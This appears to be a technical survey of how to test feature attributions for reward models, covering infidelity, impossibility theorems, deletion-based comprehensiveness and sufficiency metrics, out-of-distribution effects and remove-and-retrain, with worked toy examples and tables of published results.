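$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in S} a_i - \big[r(y) - r(y_{\setminus S})\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

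where $y_{\setminus S}$ is the response without those tokens. The result depends on how often each set comes up. Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar methods each minimise infidelity for a different choice of changes. If the changes remove one token at a time, the best attribution is single-token replacement. If they remove groups of tokens with the Shapley weights, it is the Shapley value, and if they nudge one input by a vanishing amount, it is the gradient.

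The two-hedge model shows how far the choice can move the answer. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the test edits remove both hedges and the rest remove one. If both hedges get the same attribution $a$, the infidelity is $(1-p)a^2 + p(2a+1)^2$, which is smallest at

$$a = -\frac{2p}{1+3p}$$

The reward model and the response are the same in all three cases. With only single edits, this gives 0, the replacement value. With only double edits, it gives −0.5, the Shapley value, and with the three edits in equal proportion, it gives the compromise of −1/3.

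Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, reach a similar conclusion for eight methods, including LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients. They show that all eight fit a simple linear model to the complicated one, but over different neighbourhoods of inputs and with different measures of error. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least $d$, the worst-case error of the best available linear model. If the reward is a sum of separate contributions from each token, $d$ is zero and one attribution can be right everywhere, but there is no reason to expect a reward model built on a transformer to be that simple.

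### Saturated rewards

Saturation, where adding more of a feature no longer changes the reward much, is the gradual version of the same problem. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates it with a tiny network whose output stops changing once its two inputs sum to more than 1.

A reward model might give a response with $k$ bullet points a bonus of $2(1-e^{-k})$ points. The first bullet adds 1.26 points and the tenth adds almost nothing. At ten bullets, the gradient per bullet is $2e^{-10}$, or about 0.00009. An auditor extrapolating from that gradient would expect a rewrite into plain prose to lower the reward by about 0.0009 points, but the rewrite would actually lower it by about 2.

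A complete method, such as integrated gradients, predicts this edit correctly because it attributes 0.2 points to each bullet. But it mispredicts smaller edits. For example, its attributions imply that removing five of the ten bullets lowers the reward by 1 point, when the actual drop is 0.013.

Completeness doesn't settle how to divide the total either. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it stays smaller along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half. Yet setting the second input to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0, even though integrated gradients give that input no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for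 either division "somewhat subjective". Once someone specifies the edit, the choice is no longer subjective, because one can compare each method's forecast with the actual change in output.

### Length has no location

Length is awkward for any method that assigns scores to individual tokens because, unlike hedges and bullets, it isn't located in particular words or marks. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per token to its score for content. A 300-token answer then gets 3 points for length, quite possibly more than it gets for any single phrase.

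Replacing a token with padding keeps the number of positions at 300. If the model's length bonus depends on that number, every token's attribution for length is exactly zero, and the 3 points don't show up anywhere. Deleting the token does shorten the response, but it removes the token's content as well. The attribution is then

$$a_i = c_i + \lambda$$

where $c_i$ is the effect of the content and $\lambda$ the effect of one token of length. A token at 0.31 might owe 0.30 to content and 0.01 to length, or 0.26 and 0.05. Adding any amount to every $c_i$ and taking it off $\lambda$ leaves all the attributions as they were, so the numbers for one response can't separate the two. On a heat map, a uniform 0.01 is invisible next to content effects of a few tenths.

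Estimating a feature's effect requires comparing pairs of responses, and the difference in that feature has to vary from pair to pair. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) uses a regression over many pairs of candidates to estimate how a difference in length affects a reward model's preference. It finds an effect on pairs of short moral scenarios, where the length differences vary. On a task where the candidates differ in a pronoun, swapping the pronoun always changes the length by the same amount, so the regression can't separate the effect of length from that of the pronoun.

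"Length" may also involve more than the number of tokens. *CoLD* (2025), a method for removing length bias from process reward models in mathematics, treats the bias as partly a matter of style, such as redundant phrasing and wordy transitions. It therefore combines a penalty on the token count with a second network that learns to estimate the stylistic part. Padding an answer with repeated sentences and adding worked detail both make it longer, but they may change the score by very different amounts.

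Informative answers in the training data also tend to be longer. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) studies features correlated in this way, though not in reward models. When two such features matter equally, any trained model has an equally accurate counterpart whose attributions rank them in the opposite order. Length and information are unlikely to matter exactly equally to raters, but the result is a reason not to assume that an audit of one reward model holds for a retrained version. The new model may fit the preferences just as well while relying more on length.

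### The impossibility theorem

Good mathematical properties are not enough for a method to avoid such wrong forecasts. Suppose a second toy reward model subtracts 1 only if a response contains both hedges, so one hedge alone doesn't change the reward. In each ordering that the Shapley value averages over, the whole drop now comes from the hedge added second instead of the first, so the values are again −0.5 each. Integrated gradients also give −0.5 for each hedge in both models when applied to the obvious formulas, $-(h_1+h_2-h_1h_2)$ for the first model and $-h_1h_2$ for the second.

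Removing "I think" alone would not raise the score from the first model, but it would raise the score from the second by a full point. Anyone who sees only the attributions has to make the same prediction for both models. If they predict an increase with probability $q$, they are right about the second model with probability $q$ and about the first with probability $1-q$. Their average accuracy across the two models is therefore $1/2$, the same as a coin toss.

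*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a credit-scoring case with the same structure as the second model. A short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley-based method gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a refusal letter with the top two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either unlisted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one.

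Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove the general result for methods that are complete and linear. Linear means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also needs a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy, and it concerns questions about how the output responds to changes near the input, with a baseline that lies further away. Under these conditions, there are questions for which any rule that reads the answer off the attributions has, in the worst case,

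$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Sensitivity is the chance of answering "yes" when the truth is yes, and specificity is the chance of answering "no" when the truth is no. Even with random guessing, the two add up to 1.

For a model with a single feature, completeness fixes the feature's attribution at $f(x) - f(b)$, the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. A rich model class contains two functions that have the same values at $x$ and $b$, but one rises around $x$ and the other falls. Both get the same attribution, so we can't tell from it whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up a separate function of each feature. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to finding spurious features, which are similar to shortcut cues, and to advising people how to change an unfavourable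 decision.

A word can't be increased slightly, but a similar argument works for rewrites. Suppose two reward models both give 1.4 to "Canberra, I think." and 2.0 to the version with padding in place of the hedge. "I think" therefore gets an attribution of −0.6 in both. An editor then writes "It's Canberra." The first model scores this at 2.0, and the second, which penalizes blunt answers, scores it at 1.2. The edit raises the first model's score by 0.6 and lowers the second's by 0.2, and no method that uses only padded versions could have distinguished the two models. This includes single-token replacement and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover because they are not complete in general.

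The theorem is about the worst case. It shows that for some models, attributions are useless for a given question, but a trained reward model might behave more regularly. For example, replacing a hedge with padding might usually have much the same effect as rewriting the sentence without it. Bilodeau and colleagues found results close to guessing in experiments with trained models for tabular data and images, but they did not test reward models. Edits are needed to test whether attributions do better there.

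### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that repeatedly evaluating a model can answer a precisely stated question about it, often better than a complicated attribution method does.

Many questions about reward models take little compute to answer this way. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often removing every hedge from an answer raises its score, across the hedged answers in some collection. The auditor can estimate this proportion without the attribution by scoring 400 of those answers, chosen at random, before and after the rewrite. This takes 800 runs and gives the proportion to within about 5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

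Attributions may still be useful for choosing what to edit, even if they are poor forecasts of what an edit will do. A 500-token answer has 500 single tokens to remove and nearly 125,000 pairs, and most of those edits would be a waste of time. A heat map that identified the few worth trying would be valuable. The claim that a heat map can do this is weaker than the claim that it shows how much each word contributed, and an auditor can test it by comparing edits to flagged spans with edits to unflagged ones.

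Direct queries also have limits. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be computing. They prove that gradients are not informative when the model could be any differentiable function, and that the same holds for counterfactual explanations, which report a change to the input that would alter the output. For edits, this means one successful rewrite establishes only what happened to one response. To generalize to other responses, an auditor needs a sample of them, as in the calculation above, or a reason to think the model treats them alike.

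### Naming the edits first

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the choice of edits into their definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$. The first condition, agreement, is that for every intervention in the family the forecast change $\hat{\Delta}$ and the observed change $\Delta$ satisfy

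$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

In the two-hedge example, replacement is faithful to the family of single edits with $\xi = 0$, while Shapley values need a tolerance of 0.5. For the edit that removes both hedges, Shapley values have no error and replacement needs a tolerance of 1. If the family contains all three edits, no attribution meets a tolerance below 1/3. Which method is more faithful therefore depends on the chosen family of edits.

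The second condition is validity, which requires training to have prepared the model for the altered inputs. Madsen and colleagues designed the language model Steerling-8B to meet this condition by including masked tokens throughout training, so a mask is a normal way to represent a missing word. An ordinary reward model has not been trained on padding in the middle of a sentence, whereas a fluent rewrite resembles the responses in its training data. The edits in a test may therefore be more valid than the replacements that produced the attribution. When their results disagree, one possible cause is that the padding changed the model's score in an unusual way.

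Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three choices in designing a test: which comparisons to make, how to judge the model's response in each one, and how to combine the judgements. A test might average the squared errors of the forecasts or compute the correlation between forecast and observed changes. An attribution that forecast exactly twice every observed change would score badly on the first measure and perfectly on the second. They argue that these choices should depend on the purpose of the explanation, since the general idea of faithfulness does not settle them.

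Anyone testing reward model attributions therefore has to specify the edits before scoring anything. For hedging, this means stating whether an edit removes one hedge or all of them, what wording replaces them, which responses it applies to, and how accurate the prediction has to be. Someone who chose these after seeing the results could make either method look better on the two-hedge response by reporting only the edits that remove one hedge or only the edit that removes both.

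## Deletion tests: comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Deletions are the easiest edits to specify in advance. An auditor removes the tokens that an attribution ranks highest, scores the remaining text and records how far the score fell. Researchers developed these tests on text classifiers and later applied them to text generators, so the results are better evidence about the tests than about reward attributions.

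### The two metrics

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave the tests their usual form. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets, from film reviews to fact-checking, in which people marked the passages that justify each answer. Let $m_j(x)$ be the probability that a classifier gives its predicted class $j$ for the text $x$, and let $S$ be the set of flagged tokens. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m_j(x) - m_j(x \setminus S), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m_j(x) - m_j(S)$$

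Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the flagged tokens are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the flagged tokens remain, so a low value is good. Some later papers reverse one of the signs.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree for good reason. Suppose an answer names Canberra twice and the reward model gives credit for the name only once. An attribution that flags only the first mention has zero comprehensiveness, because the second mention still earns the credit, but excellent sufficiency. If the model instead gives credit only when "Canberra" and "capital" both appear, flagging one of the two words gives high comprehensiveness and poor sufficiency.

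When DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, gradients and LIME on classifiers, the heat maps that agreed best with human markings often did not do best under deletion. Attention agreed best with the markings on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. On fact-checking, attention's comprehensiveness was 0.037, compared with 0.034 for a random ranking and 0.212 for LIME.

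Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on how the attributions rank the tokens, so multiplying every attribution by 100 would not change either score. A good score therefore supports the claim that a heat map found important words, but not the stronger claim that its values measure how important each word is.

### From probabilities to rewards

For a reward model, the score takes the place of the probability. If $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ tokens of response $y$ with the highest attributions,

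$$\text{Comp}_k = r(x,y) - r(x, y \setminus S_k), \qquad \text{Suff}_k = r(x,y) - r(x, S_k)$$

The prompt stays whole in every version, so both quantities are also changes in the reward margin over any fixed rival response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses a similar measure for text generators, the fall in the log-probability of a generated passage when the $k$ highest-ranked sources are removed. Like a reward, a log-probability has no lower limit.

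Classifier tests treat every flagged token as support for the predicted class. Reward attributions also mark tokens that lower the score, and these need a separate test in which deleting them should raise the score. Ranking tokens by the absolute size of their attributions mixes the two kinds. If bold type raises the score by 0.4 and a hedge lowers it by 0.7, deleting both raises the score by 0.3, so a perfectly accurate attribution gets a comprehensiveness of −0.3.

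The result also depends on $k$, which DeYoung and colleagues set to the average length of the human-marked passages in each dataset. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that this makes scores from different datasets incomparable. DeYoung and colleagues also average over five cut-offs: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Percentages are the natural choice for reward models too, since they usually come without human-marked passages.

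The largest deletion tends to dominate an average taken across cut-offs. For example, if the reward drops by 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.2 points at the five cut-offs, the average drop is 0.8, and more than half of it comes from deleting half the answer. Shortcut cues such as hedges and bullet markers usually take up only a few percent of a response, so an auditor looking for them would learn more from the first two cut-offs, reported separately.

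Comparing reward models with each other requires a common scale, because one model's scores may range over 5 points and another's over 50. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, divide a classifier's drop by the drop for a blank input. For rewards, this becomes

$$\text{NComp}_k = \frac{r(x,y) - r(x, y \setminus S_k)}{r(x,y) - r(x, \varnothing)}$$

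where $\varnothing$ is a response with no content. A value of 1 means that deleting the flagged tokens did as much damage as deleting everything. The ratio is unstable when an answer scores close to the blank response, and its sign reverses when the answer scores lower. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of the model's margins over a fixed set of response pairs avoids this, since there is then one divisor per model.

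Converting margins to preference probabilities would also put all models on one scale, but it hides effects on pairs with large margins. A one-point drop in the margin lowers the probability from 50% to 27% if the margin starts at 0, but only from 99.3% to 98.2% if it starts at 5.

Some normalised versions of these metrics discard information that a reward audit needs. Zhao and Aletras set negative changes to zero. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that reason about images and text, rescales each deletion curve between its two endpoints and then prevents it from rising. If deleting a hedge raises a reward, either method would erase that increase.

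### A length-matched control

Deleting almost anything from an answer may lower its score, so a raw drop means little on its own. For comparison, DeYoung and colleagues also report the metrics for random rankings, averaged over ten runs. When an attribution highlights whole spans, the random spans need to be as long as the highlighted ones.

In this invented example, a reward model adds 0.03 points for every token, plus 0.8 points if the answer contains a specific five-token phrase that names a cause. A 100-token answer opens with the phrase, so it scores 3.8. Method A flags the last 40 tokens, which are a closing summary, and Method B flags the phrase. The controls for each method are all the runs of tokens of the same length elsewhere in the answer. Any deletion that removes part of the phrase loses the 0.8 points.

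| | Method A, 40 tokens | Method B, 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Average for control runs | 1.39 | 0.15 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 2.60 | 2.85 |
| Average for control runs | 2.56 | 3.65 |

Without controls, Method A does better than Method B on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but only because it flags more text. Its span matters slightly less than an average run of 40 tokens, while Method B's phrase beats its controls by 0.8 points on both metrics.

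*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) avoids this problem when it compares types of explanation by removing the same number of tokens from a given text for every type. Controls should match the layout of the deletion as well as its size, because removing 40 scattered tokens may leave hardly any sentences intact, while removing 40 tokens in one block leaves the rest of the answer readable.

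Subtracting the control also removes a real effect, the 1.2 points that the 40 tokens flagged by Method A contribute through length. A length-matched deletion test can therefore find a phrase that affects the reward more than its length would suggest, but it can't detect a length bias.

### Text unlike anything in training

Deletion leaves fragments that are out-of-distribution, meaning they hardly resemble the texts the model was trained on. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) examines how this affects the metrics.

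Hase and colleagues argue that a model's response to text with replaced tokens depends heavily on accidents such as the random starting weights, because training never taught it how to respond to such fragments. People expect an explanation to describe what the model learned from data, but this one partly describes those accidents. Hase and colleagues find the more common objection, that nobody can tell whether the score fell because information was missing or because the text was strange, too weak. For one particular trained model, they argue, the cause is clear because the tokens were replaced and the prediction changed.

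They give the example of a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, an attribution method replaces the word with a mask token and compares the two outputs. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the mask token, which never appeared in the training data.

How tokens are removed also matters. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, ten of each per dataset, then removed random tokens in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy. Replacing the tokens with mask tokens or blocking the model's attention to them reduced accuracy the least. On film-review sentiment, zeroing the embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than using mask tokens did. Deleting the tokens lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 5 points more than blocking attention did.

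They fix this by training the classifier on damaged text. Each training batch contains every example twice, once intact and once with most of its tokens missing, under the same label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on damaged inputs. It also changed the metrics considerably. The table shows two tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and answering yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ). "Random search" tries many random sets of tokens and keeps the set that scores best on the metric itself.

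| Metric, in percentage points | Explanation | Ordinary training | Damaged text included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency on SNLI (lower is better) | LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| | Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| Comprehensiveness on BoolQ (higher is better) | LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| | Random search | 55.8 | 31.6 |

On BoolQ, random search does better than LIME under ordinary training and worse when training includes damaged text. The confidence intervals overlap, so the reversal may be chance, but with the change in training both scores fell by far more than the gap between the methods. Hase and colleagues explain that strange inputs make the metrics easier to optimise, because it is easier to find a fragment that pushes the classifier's confidence to 0 or 1. This may also partly explain why random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

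The validity condition of Madsen and colleagues also requires training on damaged text. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) meets it differently, by training a new model on text without the flagged tokens.

The repair is harder to apply to a reward model. A film review can keep its label in training after most of its words are deleted, because the label describes the original review. But a preference label compares two answers, and deleting most of the better one may make it the worse of the two, so someone would have to decide which answers should still be preferred after deletion.

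### Filling the gaps with fluent text

Another way to avoid strange inputs is to replace the flagged words with new ones. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, do this with a second language model, the editor. They trained three editors, one from GPT-J-6B and two from the smaller Pythia models, to fill gaps in a text so that the text matches a given label.

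The test starts with a text that a classifier has labelled, for instance as a positive film review. It blanks out the 10% of tokens that the attribution ranks highest, and the editor fills the gaps to make the review negative. If the classifier's label doesn't change, the test blanks out another 10%, and so on up to 50%. The fewer tokens the editor has to replace before the label changes, the more faithful the attribution is supposed to be.

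The classifier was Gemma-2b, a small language model, in two versions. One was fine-tuned for each task, and the other was a general instruction-following model used as it came. To see how strange the altered texts were, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how improbable each one was to the classifier's own language model. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if it was more improbable than 99% of the originals. The ranges below cover six attribution methods on film-review sentences:

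| How the flagged tokens were replaced | Out-of-distribution for the instruction-following model | For the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent text from an editor | 0.7–10.9% | 0.4–2.4% |
| Erased | 19.9–83.8% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Attention blocked | 62.6–80.9% | 0–0.1% |
| Mask token | 93.3–99.5% | 0–0.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 97.3–100% | 0.6–3.4% |

The editors largely solved the problem of unnatural inputs for the instruction-following model. The low figures for the fine-tuned model don't mean that its inputs were natural, since a sentence full of mask tokens is equally odd whichever model receives it. Following earlier work, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh suggest that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect unnatural text.

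Deleting the tokens with the largest gradients made about 20% of the sentences out-of-distribution, compared with 81% when deleting the tokens with the highest Shapley estimates. Some of the difference between the two methods' comprehensiveness scores could therefore come from how badly the deletions damaged the sentences.

The replacement method also affected how the attribution methods ranked. For the fine-tuned model, the rankings correlated well across replacement methods. For the instruction-following model, the three editors still produced similar rankings, but the rankings from erasing, masking and blocking attention did not agree well with the editors' rankings or with each other. The agreement among the editors is encouraging, though all three were trained with the same recipe and could share a bias.

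The numbers below show the average share of tokens that the smallest editor had to replace. A text whose label never changed counts as 50%, so the differences look smaller than they are.

| Attribution method | Fine-tuned, film reviews | Instruction-following, film reviews | Instruction-following, news topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 33.5% | 41.4% | 46.6% |
| Erasing one token at a time | 35.5% | 40.8% | 45.0% |
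| Gradient times input | 40.5% | 42.9% | 45.8% |
| Shapley estimates (KernelSHAP) | 44.1% | 43.6% | 46.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7% | 44.7% | 45.7% |
| Random | 44.6% | 44.8% | 44.9% |

Gradient size was best for the fine-tuned model and erasure for the instruction-following one. On news topics, no method consistently beat a random ranking. Integrated gradients did badly throughout, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh approximated the integral with only five steps, which may explain the poor results.

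This test also partly rewards attributions for looking plausible, because the editor has to change the text's meaning, and that is easiest when the gaps fall on words like "wonderful". An attribution that only highlighted sentiment words would score well with any accurate sentiment classifier. Checking for shortcut cues requires edits that keep the meaning, which usually means asking a language model for a careful rewrite. The measure of strangeness would also need adapting, because a reward model has a scalar head in place of next-token predictions and so can't be used to calculate how improbable a text is.

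### Better scores without better explanations

If the metrics depend on how a model treats damaged text, changing that treatment should change the scores even if the explanations stay the same. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, made this change deliberately in BERT classifiers. Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

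A detector in front of the classifier recognises whether an input is an ordinary text, a text with the flagged tokens removed, or the flagged tokens alone. Ordinary texts go to the original classifier, so their predictions and explanations don't change. For the other inputs, the system reports a confidence in the original label of 0 if the flagged tokens are missing and 1 if only the flagged tokens are present.

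On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, with no change in the classifier's accuracy. On BoolQ, integrated gradients went from 0.03 to 0.73. Even randomly chosen tokens reached 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved on film reviews without the trick. (The paper prints the same figures for random tokens on both datasets, so one set may be a copying error.)

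The experiment matters even if no developer would install such a detector, because it shows that the metrics can vary over almost their whole range while everything a user would see stays the same. Hase and colleagues moved the metrics by up to 24 points with a change to training that wasn't meant to manipulate them. With a reward model, the metrics would have no upper limit, because a detector could give damaged responses an arbitrarily low score, such as −1,000.

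Training an evaluator on damaged text doesn't remove the problem either. The EVAL-X metrics use a separate evaluator model trained on randomly masked inputs, but Hsia and colleagues got the best possible scores on them with explanations that merely encode the answer, for example by highlighting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative".

### Soft deletion

Zhao and Aletras object that deletion treats all the flagged tokens alike. Two methods that flag the same two words get the same result, even if one considers them equally important and the other puts nearly all the weight on the first. Their soft versions of the metrics damage every token in proportion to its attribution. If token $i$ has an attribution $a_i$ between 0 and 1, each number in its embedding survives with probability

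$$q_i = a_i \;\text{ for soft sufficiency}, \qquad q_i = 1 - a_i \;\text{ for soft comprehensiveness}$$

and becomes zero otherwise. There is no $k$ to choose, and few tokens disappear completely.

On four classification datasets, the soft version of comprehensiveness scored a real attribution above random numbers 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary version. For sufficiency, the rates were 46.2% and 34.9%. Chance would give 50%. Ties count as failures, and setting negative changes to zero can create ties, so the ordinary metrics may be better than these rates suggest. The results are still poor, unless the attributions were no better than random, which this kind of test can't rule out.

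Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that the soft metrics are also affected by how much text a method keeps. A method that gives high attribution values to many words keeps more of the text, which raises its sufficiency score. On film reviews with a Llama model, random attributions kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132 on soft sufficiency. Integrated gradients kept 18 words and scored 0.089.

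They corrected for this by raising each method's attributions to a power, $a_i^{\alpha}$, and choosing $\alpha$ so that every method kept the same expected share of words. They compared eight attribution methods with random numbers on a Llama and a Mistral model, over classification and text generation tasks. All eight beat random numbers on sufficiency, averaged over the five datasets. On each model, three of the eight did no better than random numbers on comprehensiveness. Any advantage appeared mostly when the test kept more than half of the words.

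Soft deletion doesn't make the inputs natural either. On yes/no questions, the damaged inputs moved one model's output on average between 1.6 and 2.4 times as far as a blank input did, so partial damage evidently affects the model in some way besides removing information. To use the soft metrics on a reward model, an auditor would also have to convert its attributions to values between 0 and 1, which loses the difference between tokens that raise the score and tokens that lower it unless the auditor tests each group separately.

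### What researchers still use the metrics for

Despite these problems, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still lists comprehensiveness and sufficiency among the main ways to measure faithfulness. In 2025 and 2026, researchers have mainly used them to rank attribution methods for text generators. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with gradients and attention on Llama-2-13b-chat, using factual questions and sentences the model has to complete with the right name. Its method was clearly ahead on comprehensiveness, but sufficiency barely separated the methods, partly because most kept the few words the model needed. *Noiser* (2025) ranks methods by the sum of the two soft metrics.

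*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies the idea to generators whose internals are inaccessible. It removes whole sentences from the prompt and uses a second model to check whether the new output still supports the original statement. Removing whole sentences leaves more natural text than removing scattered words. But a generator can often produce a plausible output from memory without the relevant sentence, which limits what any deletion can show.

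These results all compare methods on one model, and absolute values are harder to interpret, as Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) show in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*. They took passages that people had marked as the reasons for a label and measured their sufficiency on four small classifiers. Sufficiency was positive overall for BERT but negative overall for ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size, which means that ModernBERT was more confident when it saw only the marked words. Passages with good sufficiency were no easier for a model to learn to identify, and training a model to attend to them did not reliably help. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency mostly reflects the effect of the surrounding words. In one review, for example, the phrase "the greatest family-oriented" looked more positive without the rest of its sentence. A sufficiency of 0.2 is therefore not very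 informative about an explanation unless it can be compared with the sufficiency of another explanation of the same texts.

### Deleting parts of a scored response

None of these works applies the metrics to a reward model, where deletion raises further difficulties. The most basic is that deletion damages the quality the model is supposed to judge. A negative film review with a third of its words missing is still negative, so a sentiment classifier should ideally still label it that way. But removing a third of the words from an answer makes it worse, and even a perfect grader would give it a lower score. A large drop in reward may therefore correctly reflect the damage to the text. Matched controls help if they damage the text about as much.

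Deletion also shortens the response, which matters if the model rewards length. Replacing the flagged tokens with padding keeps the number of tokens the same but makes the input unusual in a different way. Wu and colleagues note that the padding token of the Qwen models they use also marks the boundaries between documents in pretraining. They replace only one token at a time, but a sufficiency test that keeps the top 5% of tokens would replace the other 95% of the response with boundary markers. Running the test once with deletion and once with padding would at least show whether the result depends on this choice.

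The position of the deleted tokens matters more than in many classifiers, because a reward model computes its score from the hidden state at the last token. If the attribution flags the final full stop, as most of the maps Koo and colleagues examined would, deleting it makes the model compute the score at a different word. A drop in the score could then come from the missing full stop or from the new position. An auditor can avoid this by keeping the closing tokens in every version, including the controls, and testing those tokens separately by replacing them instead of deleting them.

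A high score for the flagged tokens alone is weak evidence too. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows that leading reward models can score meaningless text above good answers, although random tokens score low. A fragment might therefore pass a sufficiency test for reasons unrelated to how the model scored the full response.

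## Retraining without the flagged tokens, and planting known shortcuts

Researchers can avoid the problem of unnatural inputs by training a new model on text with the same kind of gaps, but this no longer tests the original model. They also deliberately train models to use a shortcut, so that they know what a correct attribution should flag before they compute one.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR) for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They trained a network, computed attributions for the pixels of every training and test image, and replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with an average colour. They then trained five new networks from random starting weights on each altered training set and measured their accuracy on test images altered in the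 same way. If an attribution method is good, removing its highest-ranked pixels should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original network was right 76.68% of the time. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut this to 0.5%, but networks trained on images altered this way still reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike those the original network was trained on, not because information was lost.

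Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all seemed to work without retraining. With retraining, they did no better than a random ranking on any of three image collections, and often did worse. Two methods did far better than random. Both compute gradients for many noisy copies of the image; one then averages the squared gradients, and the other takes the variance of the gradients. Averaging the same gradients without squaring them brought no improvement.

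*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent "blurriness bias", so its ranking of methods may partly reflect how blurry their attribution maps are. Text could have a similar problem if one method flags whole phrases and another flags scattered words, because a language model can often guess a single missing word from its neighbours.

### Masking again after each retraining

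ROAR can also misjudge a faithful attribution when the text contains redundant cues. If a classifier relies on "great" in the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a faithful attribution flags that word. A new classifier trained without "great" can learn from "liked" and do just as well, so the attribution looks useless.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, address this with Recursive ROAR. They mask the top 10% of tokens, retrain, compute new attributions with the retrained model, and repeat until every token is masked. In the second round, a faithful attribution should flag "liked". They mask words instead of deleting them so that each text keeps its length.

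They summarise the result as a share of the possible loss of accuracy. If $b(t)$ is the accuracy after masking a random fraction $t$ of the tokens, and $p(t)$ the accuracy after masking the same fraction by attribution, the score is

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 [b(t) - p(t)]\,dt}{\int_0^1 [b(t) - b(1)]\,dt}$$

A score of 0 means no better than random, and 100% means that accuracy fell to its floor immediately. The experiments covered eight datasets and two kinds of classifier, RoBERTa and an older recurrent network (LSTM) with a single attention layer. Three of the datasets show how much the results varied:

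| Dataset and classifier | Attention | Gradient size | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | 29.8% | 3.1% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | – | 25.4% | 16.9% | 35.1% |
| Sentence inference (SNLI), LSTM | 36.5% | 18.7% | −10.7% | −13.9% |
| Sentence inference (SNLI), RoBERTa | – | 50.7% | 41.0% | 56.7% |
| Synthetic stories (bAbI-3), LSTM | 77.7% | 73.0% | 53.9% | 25.9% |
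| Synthetic stories (bAbI-3), RoBERTa | – | 34.0% | 22.4% | −27.9% |

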